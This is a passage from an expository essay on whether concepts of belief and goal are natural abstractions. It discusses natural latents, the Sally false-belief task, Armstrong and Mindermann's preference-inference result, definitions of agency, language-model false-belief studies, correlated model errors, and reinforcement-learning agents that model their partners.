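If the walker switched in only one walk in a thousand, the error would be small and the goal would still be an approximate natural latent. Each goal is also an approximate natural latent within its own half if the observer divides that half again, though the parts are then shorter and the error is larger. So under the theorem, a goal is more likely to qualify if it lasts long enough for at least two separate stretches of behaviour to reveal it. For example, a wish to get home is more likely to qualify than a passing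 urge to look in a shop window.

### Adding a false belief

Suppose the walker is Sally and her marble is at one end of the corridor. For now, the observer can see where the marble is and knows that Sally wants it. If Sally also always knows where it is, the observer gains nothing by tracking her belief separately, as with the chess program.

Suppose instead that in 30% of the trials someone moves the marble to the other end without Sally noticing. In about 30% of the trials where the marble is on the right, she mostly walks left in the first half. When she does, she also mostly walks left in the second half 99.7% of the time. An observer who knows where the marble is can therefore still learn a lot about the second half from the first, so the marble's location doesn't mediate between them. Sally's belief does, and either half reveals her belief about as well as it revealed the walker's goal.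 So her belief is an approximate natural latent that differs from the state of the world.

Like the probes for Noor's belief, the theorem can't distinguish what Sally believes from what she last saw, because it treats two latents as equivalent if each is a function of the other.

So far the observer has known what Sally wants. If Sally might want either to reach the marble or to stay away from it, her steps fit two different combinations of belief and desire:

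| Sally believes the marble is | She wants to | She walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on the left | reach it | left |
| on the right | stay away from it | left |
| on the right | reach it | right |
| on the left | stay away from it | right |

Her steps reveal only the direction she is heading in, which her belief and desire jointly determine. That direction is the natural latent. Her belief alone doesn't mediate between the two halves of her steps, and it isn't redundant, because neither half reveals it. Her belief and desire together do mediate, but they aren't redundant either, because neither half of her steps reveals which pair she has.

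More data could help if it included walks in which the observer already knew what Sally believed. For example, each half could also include walks that Sally takes just after watching someone put down a second marble. If she walks towards it, she likes marbles, and the observer can use that to infer her belief about the first one. Both halves need both kinds of walk. If the first half showed only her desire and the second only her direction, the observer would have to combine them to find her belief, and redundancy would fail. It is an open question how best to extend the theory to information that only appears when parts are combined.

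Even with the second marble, the observer has to assume that Sally believes what she sees, because her steps would be the same if she always believed the opposite of what she saw and always wanted to avoid marbles.

### Why simplicity does not choose between beliefs and goals

That last possibility is a case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and bias. They count false beliefs among the human limitations that make behaviour depart from what the reward function would recommend. A pair fits the person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, if

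p(R) = π

Many pairs of a reward and a planner fit any given policy. Sally may want the marble and plan sensibly from a mistaken belief. She may also want nothing and have a planner that produces the same steps whatever the reward. In a third pair, she gets a reward for each step she actually takes, and her planner takes the most rewarding step available. In a fourth, she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner always does the opposite of what would be sensible.

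Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't single out the first account, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for any pair that fits can compute the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. So the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

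An observer can restore a unique answer by making further assumptions about the planner or the reward. The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often and make random mistakes. This would fail for Sally, because her mistakes are systematic. An observer who assumed that she knew where the marble was and made occasional random mistakes would see her walk steadily towards the wrong end and conclude that she wanted to be there. The observer needs assumptions closer to those psychologists make in a false-belief task, that people generally believe what they last saw and that a child who comes back for a marble wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want, and that they can't have learned them from observation alone.

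Both accounts predict the same steps, so an observer who only wants to predict Sally's steps can use either, but someone trying to help her could do harm by acting on the reversed one. The reversed belief also carries the same information as the original with its labels swapped, so the two observers share a latent by the theorem's standard. The result does not show that the concept of a goal is useless for prediction. It takes the whole policy as given, whereas a real predictor has to work the policy out from limited data. The shortest way to compute the policy may be to store a goal and search for actions that reach it, and a degenerate pair would then contain that same computation.

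But a system could carry all the information in Sally's belief and desire without dividing it into a belief and a desire as people do. If people divide it using assumptions they couldn't get from behaviour alone, a system that learned only from behaviour might divide it differently.

### The same predictions about the same data

The assumption that matters most for language models is that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the predictions agree exactly. They also assume that both observers divide the data into the same parts. *Condensation and relevance*, a LessWrong post about condensation, a related theory of shared concepts, likewise points out that both theories start by assuming that two agents' models already correspond on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

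Two language models trained on much the same text come close to meeting this assumption, because both predict the next word and good models will often give similar probabilities. If the two halves of a story about Sally share a natural latent, the theorem is a reason to expect both models to represent it. This is true whether the latent comes from a structure that all agents share, from how people behave, or from how people write about minds.

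Suppose horoscope columns always describe Leos as bold and Virgos as fussy. If the signs' names were removed from a large set of columns, a reader could still work out the sign from either half of a long column, and the two halves might be nearly independent given the sign. The sign would then be a natural latent of the columns, and any two models would both carry it if they predicted the columns well and each had a latent that mediated between the halves. It wouldn't follow that star signs predict how people behave. Beliefs do help to predict what people do, so the comparison isn't exact, but we can't tell the two cases apart using a theorem about the columns.

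The theorem doesn't cover systems with different data. A network that watches people through a camera doesn't predict words, so it shares no X₁ and X₂ with a language model until someone finds observations that both predict, such as which container Sally will open. Even if both had seen the same walker, one that had seen a single step in each half would have much weaker grounds for tracking the goal than one that had seen nine. Some critics object that the natural abstraction hypothesis can't be tested, partly because a defender can attribute any failure to converge to a difference in data.

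Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect convergence beyond the cases their theorem covers. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that can pass on only limited information will tend to represent it. For the walker, recording the directions of nine steps takes up to nine bits, while the goal takes one bit and is nearly as useful for predicting the second half of the walk. Second, a natural latent is the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system with unreliable or missing inputs will tend to track it. For example, someone who relies on the goal isn't misled by one step in the wrong direction.

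Both reasons would apply to an AI that had never read human text, so they support the world-structure explanation. But they are informal, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and they apply only where a natural latent exists in the system's own data. As empirical evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find concepts people recognise inside neural networks, and that separately trained networks resemble each other. This evidence comes mostly from observers with much in common, because babies share a world and a species with the adults who teach them, and many neural networks share training data.

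### Definitions of agency that do not mention people

The calculation for the walker works whether or not the walker wants anything. A coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time gives the same figures over 18 tosses, and nobody would say that the coin has a goal. So a definition of agency has to add something to the conditions for a natural latent. If that addition doesn't refer to humans, the definition also shows how a very different observer might come to use the concept of a goal.

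Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to predict what a system will do. One treats it as a device, with a rule that gives its response to each input. The other treats it as an agent that acts, with some mistakes, to reach a goal. For each kind of description they average the predictions of many possible devices or agents, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each, M_device and M_agent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

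P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
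| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changes target midway, if the agent must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| Changes target midway, if the agent may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, slightly |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds favour an agent by more than 900 to 1. The triangle that changes target behaves much like the walker that switches goals. A single fixed goal explains its path worse than a device does, but a goal that occasionally switches explains it much better.

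The observer in this experiment is a program with no human vocabulary, but Orseau and colleagues gave it the list of four possible goals, and they describe their definition as only "mostly" non-anthropocentric. The definition also depends on the observer's limits. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. An observer with unlimited computing power could include a general-purpose planner in its mechanical description, and the concept of an agent would then shorten that description very little. This suggests that goals are most useful to observers who lack the computing power to work everything out from the mechanism.

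The experiment doesn't model beliefs separately. The general framework allows an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings, but the agents in the grid know where everything is. If the only possible goals were the box and the basket, the program would describe Sally as wanting the box. It would predict her steps correctly without representing her false belief.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly might then count as an agent with the goal of reducing the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

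One of their examples is a mouse that starts between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. When experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns about the change, it starts choosing left, whereas a biased coin would keep the same odds.

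By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that when a system is trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. Other definitions are much broader. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents and allows any agent to have any goal. If a definition is too broad, we learn little about the world by calling something an agent, since by one theorem an observer can describe any joint process as a set of interacting agents.

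Kenton and colleagues don't set out to define belief, but their test depends on something close to it. The mouse changes its choice only if it is aware that the cheese has moved. If experimenters change the cheese's usual location for every trial, the mouse has a chance to learn. If they move it once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes to the old place, as Sally does. Any observer that could make both kinds of change, and could tell which changes the mouse had noticed, would see the difference between where the mouse expects the cheese to be and where it is.

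## How training on human text could produce the agreement by itself

A language model's training text is full of sentences that state beliefs outright, like "Sally thinks the marble is in the box". The model therefore doesn't have to work out from behaviour where Sally expects her marble to be, or where a mouse expects the cheese to be.

### Verbs, clauses and stories

In "Sally thinks the marble is in the box", the verb "thinks" takes a whole clause, "the marble is in the box", and the sentence can be true even when that clause is false. Most verbs don't work this way. If Sally moved the marble to the box, then the marble was in the box. "Wants" takes a clause about something that may never happen, as in "Sally wants to open the box". By learning which words follow these verbs, a network gets direct evidence that a character can think something that is false in the story or want something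 she doesn't get.

Stories also show the circumstances in which people hold false beliefs. For example, a character leaves, somebody moves her things, and when she comes back, the narrator mentions that she thinks they are where she left them. From thousands of such scenes, a model can learn that the old location tends to follow "thinks" when the character was away during the move.

Training pushes the model towards whatever writers usually put next. Suppose that a share q of such sentences continue with the old location, and that the model gives the old location a probability p. Its average error is

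−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If writers name the old location 80% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 0.8, even if real people in that position would always go there. So the model learns how people attribute beliefs, including any mistakes they make.

If models learned these concepts by imitating human text, they should copy human quirks and errors, and their performance should vary with the wording and language of a story. The world-structure explanation gives no reason to expect either result, since where Sally looks depends on what she saw, not on which verb appears in the question. Finding the quirks would support the imitation explanation but wouldn't rule out world structure, because a model could have a concept of belief that reflects the structure of the world and still pick up human habits of speech.

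### The same stories for models and people

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models from five families with 613 people. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her do it or is out buying snacks. The passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the" or at a sentence about his action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the". The study used 12 stories like this, each in 16 versions that also vary the order in which the two locations appear, for a total of 192 passages.

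Each person completed one passage. For each model, the researchers calculated

log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

which is positive when the model favours the garage. A model is sensitive to what David knows if this number is reliably higher when he was out.

After a correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive, all in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% and reached 74.5% in the best model, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. It rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. All seven larger models in an additional test were sensitive, but the best scored only 73.4%. The researchers left out the leading companies' closed models, whose training they couldn't inspect, so these scores aren't an upper limit for language models in general.

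What David knew had a larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. It also helped predict people's answers even after the researchers accounted for a model's probabilities. So the statistics of language, as these models learned them, are enough to produce some sensitivity to belief, but less than people have. People may get the rest from perception, social life or innate abilities, or the text may contain information that these models failed to extract. The result doesn't favour the world-structure explanation either, because 27 models learned to predict text without becoming reliably sensitive to what David knew.

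The verb "thinks" had a different effect. Both people and models were more likely to name the garage after "David thinks" than after a sentence about his action, whether or not he had watched Marta move the wine. "Thinks" multiplied the fitted odds of naming the garage by about 2.8 for people and about 2.9 for the median model. The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

Trott and colleagues suggest that this comes from a convention of speech. Someone who is sure that David is right will usually say that he "knows" where the wine is, so saying that he "thinks" so suggests he may be wrong. That suggestion has no bearing on where David will go. This half of the result implies that language statistics alone could, in principle, produce a human habit at full strength. However, the test was not very demanding. The models' effects ranged from one in the opposite direction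 to one more than ten times the human effect, and most plausible human effects would have fallen within that range.

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same passages to 17 models from six families. They searched the training data of two families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and ruled out that it contained the stories. The word "thinks" improved the models' answers about false beliefs and worsened their answers about true ones. Larger models were also better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. If models were finding better ways to predict the characters as they grew, both should have improved. Adults also find the true-belief versions slightly harder, but the gap is much wider in the models, so they seem to exaggerate a human pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also isolated a direction in a model's activity that corresponds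 to "think", and used steering to identify it as the cause of the behaviour.

### How the ability develops during training

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia published copies of their models from many points in training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used these copies to trace how the models' answers to the 192 passages changed.

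The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, although it was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. A model therefore needs both size and far more text than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Every explanation predicts some improvement with more text, but the amount needed makes it unlikely that people learn about beliefs from language statistics alone.

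The pattern of answers is more useful for telling the explanations apart. From the accuracies that Rivière and colleagues report for the largest OLMo 2 model, averaged over its initial training, one can work out how often it favoured the object's starting place (the garage, in David's story):

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David was out | 67.5% | 29.5% |
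| David watched the move | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Changing the verb shifted the answers by 28 to 38 percentage points, while changing what David saw shifted them by only 8 to 18. Some of the verb's effect is reasonable, since "goes to get the wine from" suggests that the wine is there. But a system that tracked David's beliefs to predict his actions should respond mainly to what he saw.

Late in the initial training, the model suddenly got better at predicting David's action when he had a false belief, but at the same time got worse at completing "David thinks" when his belief was true. In both cases, its answers shifted towards the starting place, so part of the apparent progress may have been a stronger general preference for that answer.

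The researchers then replaced David's name with Marta's in the last sentence of every passage. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. The largest OLMo 2 model still tended to favour the garage after "Marta thinks", and it leaned further towards the garage when David had been out, even though his absence doesn't change what Marta knows. This is hard to explain if the model was tracking each character's beliefs separately, but easy to explain if it had learned that stories of this kind usually end with someone looking in the wrong place.

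The model learned to report where the wine was at the start and at the end before it became good at the belief questions, which is a sensible order. But when the researchers asked who had put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a unified ability to reason about minds.

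### The same questions in five languages

If models learn about belief from particular words, their performance should also depend on the language of the story. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *XToM* with ten models and 900 stories and dialogues, in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Human annotators corrected machine translations of the stories and replaced the English names with neutral labels such as "Person 1".

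The models answered questions about the facts of a conversation accurately and consistently in all five languages. All of them except DeepSeek R1 did much worse on questions about beliefs, and their answers often changed with the language. On the set of conversations, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese. Even DeepSeek R1's score varied by language, with 84.3% in Chinese and 75.5% in English. Larger models were more consistent about facts but not necessarily about beliefs.

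The factual questions are a useful control because they show that the models understood the translated conversations. But belief questions are also harder. When a model's answer is uncertain, any small change can alter it, so inconsistency across languages doesn't prove that the model has a separate concept of belief in each. There is also some evidence of a shared concept. When Chan and colleagues trained two small models further on belief questions in one language, the models usually improved in the others too.

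### Small changes to a familiar story

An older test is to reword a story within one language. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of two standard stories that GPT-3.5 had answered questions about correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Each change made a different answer correct, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the standard one.

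de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated most of these tests on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote a new story for each kind of change, in case the models had learned Ullman's versions from their training data. The last column of the table adds up the four models' marks on two questions per story.

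| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief | Marks for the four newer models, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 7.5 |
| Sam can't read the label | 98% | 6.5 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 7.5 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 7 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 1 |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 0 |
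| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% | 8 |

Most of the failures of 2023 had disappeared in models available in 2025, although the test was small, with only one story for each change. The new stories for the two changes that remained difficult involved an object in plain view. Claude reasoned that a story about a flower moved from the top of a chest to a suitcase was a "classic false belief task" and concluded that the flower's owner would look on the chest.

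Models that fail false-belief tests with transparent containers may be making a mistake about vision rather than repeating a memorised answer. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed these tests because they didn't infer that someone who sees the container also recognises what is in it. According to a review chapter by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out this kind of inference. A model that doesn't realise John can see the cat should conclude that he still has a false belief, so its reasoning about belief would be correct.

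That defence doesn't work for another of Ullman's tests, in which he asked GPT-3.5 about Mark, who had moved the cat to the box himself. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, but Mark doesn't need to see the cat to know that he put it in the box. The largest OLMo 2 model made the same mistake about Marta. This mistake is better evidence of a copied story pattern than the failures with glass and plastic.

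### Why many models are not many witnesses

Trott and colleagues studied 41 models from only five families. Models within a family often share training data, and many of the 41 were versions of the same network before and after instruction tuning. The researchers found that models from the same family gave similar answers, and that accurate models also resembled one another.

Different model families also have overlapping training text, and some developers train one model on the output of another. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a Qwen model on text generated by its R1 model. The training data can also include the psychological tests. Chan and colleagues found that some models' responses matched stories from ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief questions. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4's training data probably included published tests on which it later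 matched or exceeded human scores.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose n models each give a measurement with the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their measurements is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r were 0.9, a figure assumed here for illustration, 41 models would count as 41/37, or about 1.1. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

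| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 41 models | 1,000 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 41 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many models one adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

The figure of 0.59 was measured on a different task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities whose exact values nobody could look up. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would count as 1.65 independent answers. They point out that similar training text could cause the correlation, but so could the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key.

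Results from multiple-choice tests are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. On HELM, another leaderboard, the figure was 60%. Both rates are at least about double the study's baselines. Agreement was higher for related models, reaching 97% for two Llama models, one of which was built on a relative of the other. It was also higher for more accurate models. In a small exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found some wrong answers that both models gave with high confidence.

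Two models may pick the same wrong answer just because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating from the other models in the sample how tempting each wrong answer is. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time, independently. When at least one is wrong, both are wrong 25% of the time. If the other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, we would expect the pair to give the same wrong answer in 15% of the cases where at least one is wrong. Only agreement above that level suggests a special connection between the two.

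This correction is sensible for finding related pairs, but it would hide the influence of human text, which matters for agency concepts. If human text led every model to the same mistake, the method would treat that mistake as a tempting answer because the other models made it too.

Averaging also can't reduce a bias that all models share. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, every model's average error was in the same direction. Combining 15 models with independent biases would have reduced the bias by a factor of almost four, but combining these models did not reduce it at all. The effective-number formula may therefore give too high a number for agency concepts. If reading human text is enough to give a model a concept of belief, it is enough for all 41 models, and testing a forty-second would not help determine whether the concept has another source.

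### Where the text got its concepts

But people attribute mental states to one another partly because this helps them predict what others will do, as Rivière and colleagues also note. On this view, human text records concepts that people have tested over a very long time, so a model that copies the concept of belief from it has copied one that helps predict behavior.

The reply is right that copying a concept doesn't make it arbitrary, just as a news agency's report may well be true however many newspapers reprint it. But the reply's evidence is human experience with these concepts, and the agreement among language models adds very little to that evidence.

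That experience is mostly with other people, so it supports the human-behaviour explanation more than the world-structure one. People also have an advantage in predicting one another because they can imagine what they would do in the other person's place. A system with a very different mind couldn't rely on that and might find another method easier.

Some of the ways people talk about minds survive for reasons other than predicting behaviour. The hint of doubt in "David thinks" helps a speaker be careful about what she claims, but it makes both people and models worse at answering questions when David is right. People also talk about intentions to decide whom to blame. A model trained on text would learn these uses along with the predictive ones, so each part of the concept needs its own evidence that it helps predict what agents do.

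The reply applies to an AI that has to predict people, whatever its design. But people's success in predicting one another is weak evidence that a concept of belief would also help an AI that dealt only with ant colonies or trading programs.

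## Agents trained by reward without human text

Some AI systems have only interacted with other programs. In reinforcement learning, a network observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The networks described here read nothing, so they couldn't pick up the word "wants" or the stories in which people use it. If one of them still learns to represent what another agent is trying to do, imitation of human text can't explain it.

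### When it pays to model another agent

Suppose two agents each choose between a left and a right landmark, and they earn a reward only if they choose different ones. The partner goes left with probability q. An agent with a fixed habit does best by always taking the landmark its partner visits less often, and it then succeeds with probability max(q, 1 − q). An agent that works out from the partner's first steps where it is heading, and gets this right with probability a, succeeds with probability a. So inferring the partner's goal improves the success rate by

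a − max(q, 1 − q)

If a is 0.95 and the partner is equally likely to go either way, the gain is 45 percentage points. If the partner goes left 99% of the time, the habit works better than the inference. Training reinforces only what increases reward, so it does not favor representing goals when the partner is predictable.

Even when partners vary, an agent may need only a simple reaction to them. If the partner's position shows where it is going, the agent can follow the rule "take the landmark farther from the partner". If the agent's best action is the same whatever the partner wants, it gains nothing by finding out what that is. Learning from others may not require modelling their minds either. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) use simulations of reinforcement learning to study how simple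 social cues can pass on knowledge of an environment without any agent inferring what another believes.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues ran an early test in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018). They trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a plane. The agents shared a reward that was higher when every landmark had an agent nearby and lower when agents collided, so they did best if each went to a different landmark. At every step, each agent received 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

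After training, Matiisen and colleagues used a linear probe to predict, from one agent's activity, which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. The probe was right 50 to 70% of the time when applied to the first of the network's two hidden layers, compared with 33% for guessing. It did worse with the second hidden layer and with the raw observation, and no better than chance with the agent's actions. The first layer gets all its information from the observation, so the researchers conclude that the network had learned to make other agents' goals more explicit.

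Part of this result has simpler explanations. A layer of 128 units gives a linear probe many more combinations of the 14 numbers to work with, even in an untrained network, and the study doesn't include one for comparison. The agent's own plan could also help the probe. If an agent is going to landmark 1 and the three agents always end up at different landmarks, a probe that detects this plan can rule out landmark 1 for another agent and guess that agent's landmark correctly half the time. Only accuracy above 50% would then require information about that agent in particular.

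The network also had no memory, and its input didn't include the other agents' velocities, so it had no information about which way they were moving. It may have represented little more than which agent was closest to which landmark. That helps predict where an agent will go, but it is a very minimal concept of a goal.

The probe results come from training in which the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in every episode. Under standard training, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could do well by always naming it. The researchers then put an agent from standard training together with two simple programs, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark, so the agent only had to take the third. The table shows how often all three landmarks ended up covered in one training run, and other runs showed a similar pattern.

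| Agent | Favourite landmark | How often it took its favourite with its usual partners | Success when only its favourite was free | Success when only its least favourite was free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | landmark 1 | 74% | 65% | 3% |
| 2 | landmark 2 | 75% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | landmark 3 | 99% | 78% | 2% |

(The third column counts only the episodes in which the three agents covered all the landmarks, which was 48% of them.)

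These agents had learned their partners' habits, as one would expect when the partners are predictable. An agent that instead chose its landmark by working out where the others were going should have done about equally well whichever landmark was free.

Shuffling the order of the agents made those habits less useful, and agents trained this way succeeded about as often with the fixed-landmark programs as with each other. So the agents whose activity revealed their partners' goals could also work with unfamiliar partners, which is some evidence that they used this information. But the researchers never changed that activity to see whether the agents' choices would change.

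### A kitchen with fast and slow partners

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks in a small kitchen earn a reward for each soup they deliver. The cooks have two jobs, preparing the ingredients and serving the soup, and each partner has its own speed at each job. The researchers set these speeds by making the partner wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions.

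The agent being trained, which I'll call the learner here only for lack of a better name, always waited two steps.

It could also tell its partner which job to do. It had a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, but no component for modelling other agents and no reward for doing so. By contrast, the observer network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) was designed to predict other agents.

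The researchers tested the learner with waiting times of 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, some of which were new. It earned more than both an agent without memory and one trained with a single partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster.

They then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the learner's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the learner spent time with its partner. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

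- Learners that met many partners and could assign the jobs had the most information about their partners' speeds.
- Learners that had trained with only one partner had less.
- Learners that met many partners but couldn't assign the jobs had the least.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent learns to model its partner when it can influence what the partner does. This fits the reasoning about landmarks, because a partner's speed matters much more to a cook who can act on it. When the researchers made the learner itself faster, it settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on its partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn the game.

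The second group's result is puzzling because those learners had no reason during training to tell partners apart, yet their memories still contained some information about the speeds of partners they had never met. Perhaps any network that keeps track of the kitchen will also store some information about how quickly ingredients arrive. Learners that could assign jobs could also see their partner do both, whereas the third group depended on a switch halfway through for this. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what the learners saw as well as from what was worth remembering.

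The learner could revise its estimate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The rate of soup delivery recovered, the learner usually gave the new partner the other job, and its memory moved towards the pattern typical of such partners.

A further experiment used "blind" learners, which received information only about their own square and what they were holding. Their partners varied in how often they acted at random. The blind learners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for learners trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The researchers describe this as partner modelling too, but soup counts are weaker evidence than a probe, because a rule such as "if no ingredients have arrived for a while, fetch them yourself" might work just as well as modelling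 the partner.

The probes found the partner's ability, which isn't strictly an agency concept. A conveyor belt also has a speed, and a cook could learn to allow for a slow belt without treating it as having aims. The learner had little need to infer which job its partner was trying to do, because the learner had assigned that job.

The researchers also did not intervene on the learner's memory. They suggest a test that would come close, in which the learner starts a new episode with the memory from an earlier one, to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. A stricter version would give the learner the memory of a partner with the opposite strengths. If it then assigned the wrong job at first, that would be good evidence that it relies on the stored information.

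### Mice, chasers and explorers

In a *Nature* study, *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) did intervene. They first used miniature microscopes to record the activity of neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps to regulate social behaviour, while pairs of mice interacted freely. They recorded 9,006 excitatory neurons from 13 pairs and 3,331 inhibitory neurons from 14 pairs.

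They then looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains. Let X and Y hold the activity of the two mice, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. The method finds two lists of weights, u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

cov(Xu, Yv)

Here Xu is a weighted sum of the activity of the first mouse's neurons at each moment, and Yv is the same for the second mouse. The method then finds further pairs of weights at right angles to the earlier ones. To rule out coincidence, the researchers shifted one mouse's recording in time relative to the other's and kept only the pairs that gave a stronger relationship than almost all the shifted versions. The directions defined by these weights make up each mouse's shared neural subspace.

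This subspace contained about 30% of the variation in the inhibitory neurons and about 5% in the excitatory ones. When a divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared directions. The shared activity also carried information about the partner's movements that were unrelated to the mouse's own, so it didn't just reflect coordinated movement.

The artificial agents lived on a 10-by-10 grid. An explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares, and a chaser earned rewards for colliding with the explorer. Each had its own recurrent network and could see the other only when it was nearby. After training, their networks also had shared directions. Agents trained without rewards for colliding had almost no shared directions, even when they could see the whole grid.

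To test whether the shared activity mattered, the researchers removed it from the chaser. If h is the chaser's activity at one moment and the columns of W are the ten strongest shared directions, the chaser had to choose its next move from

h′ = h − WWᵀh

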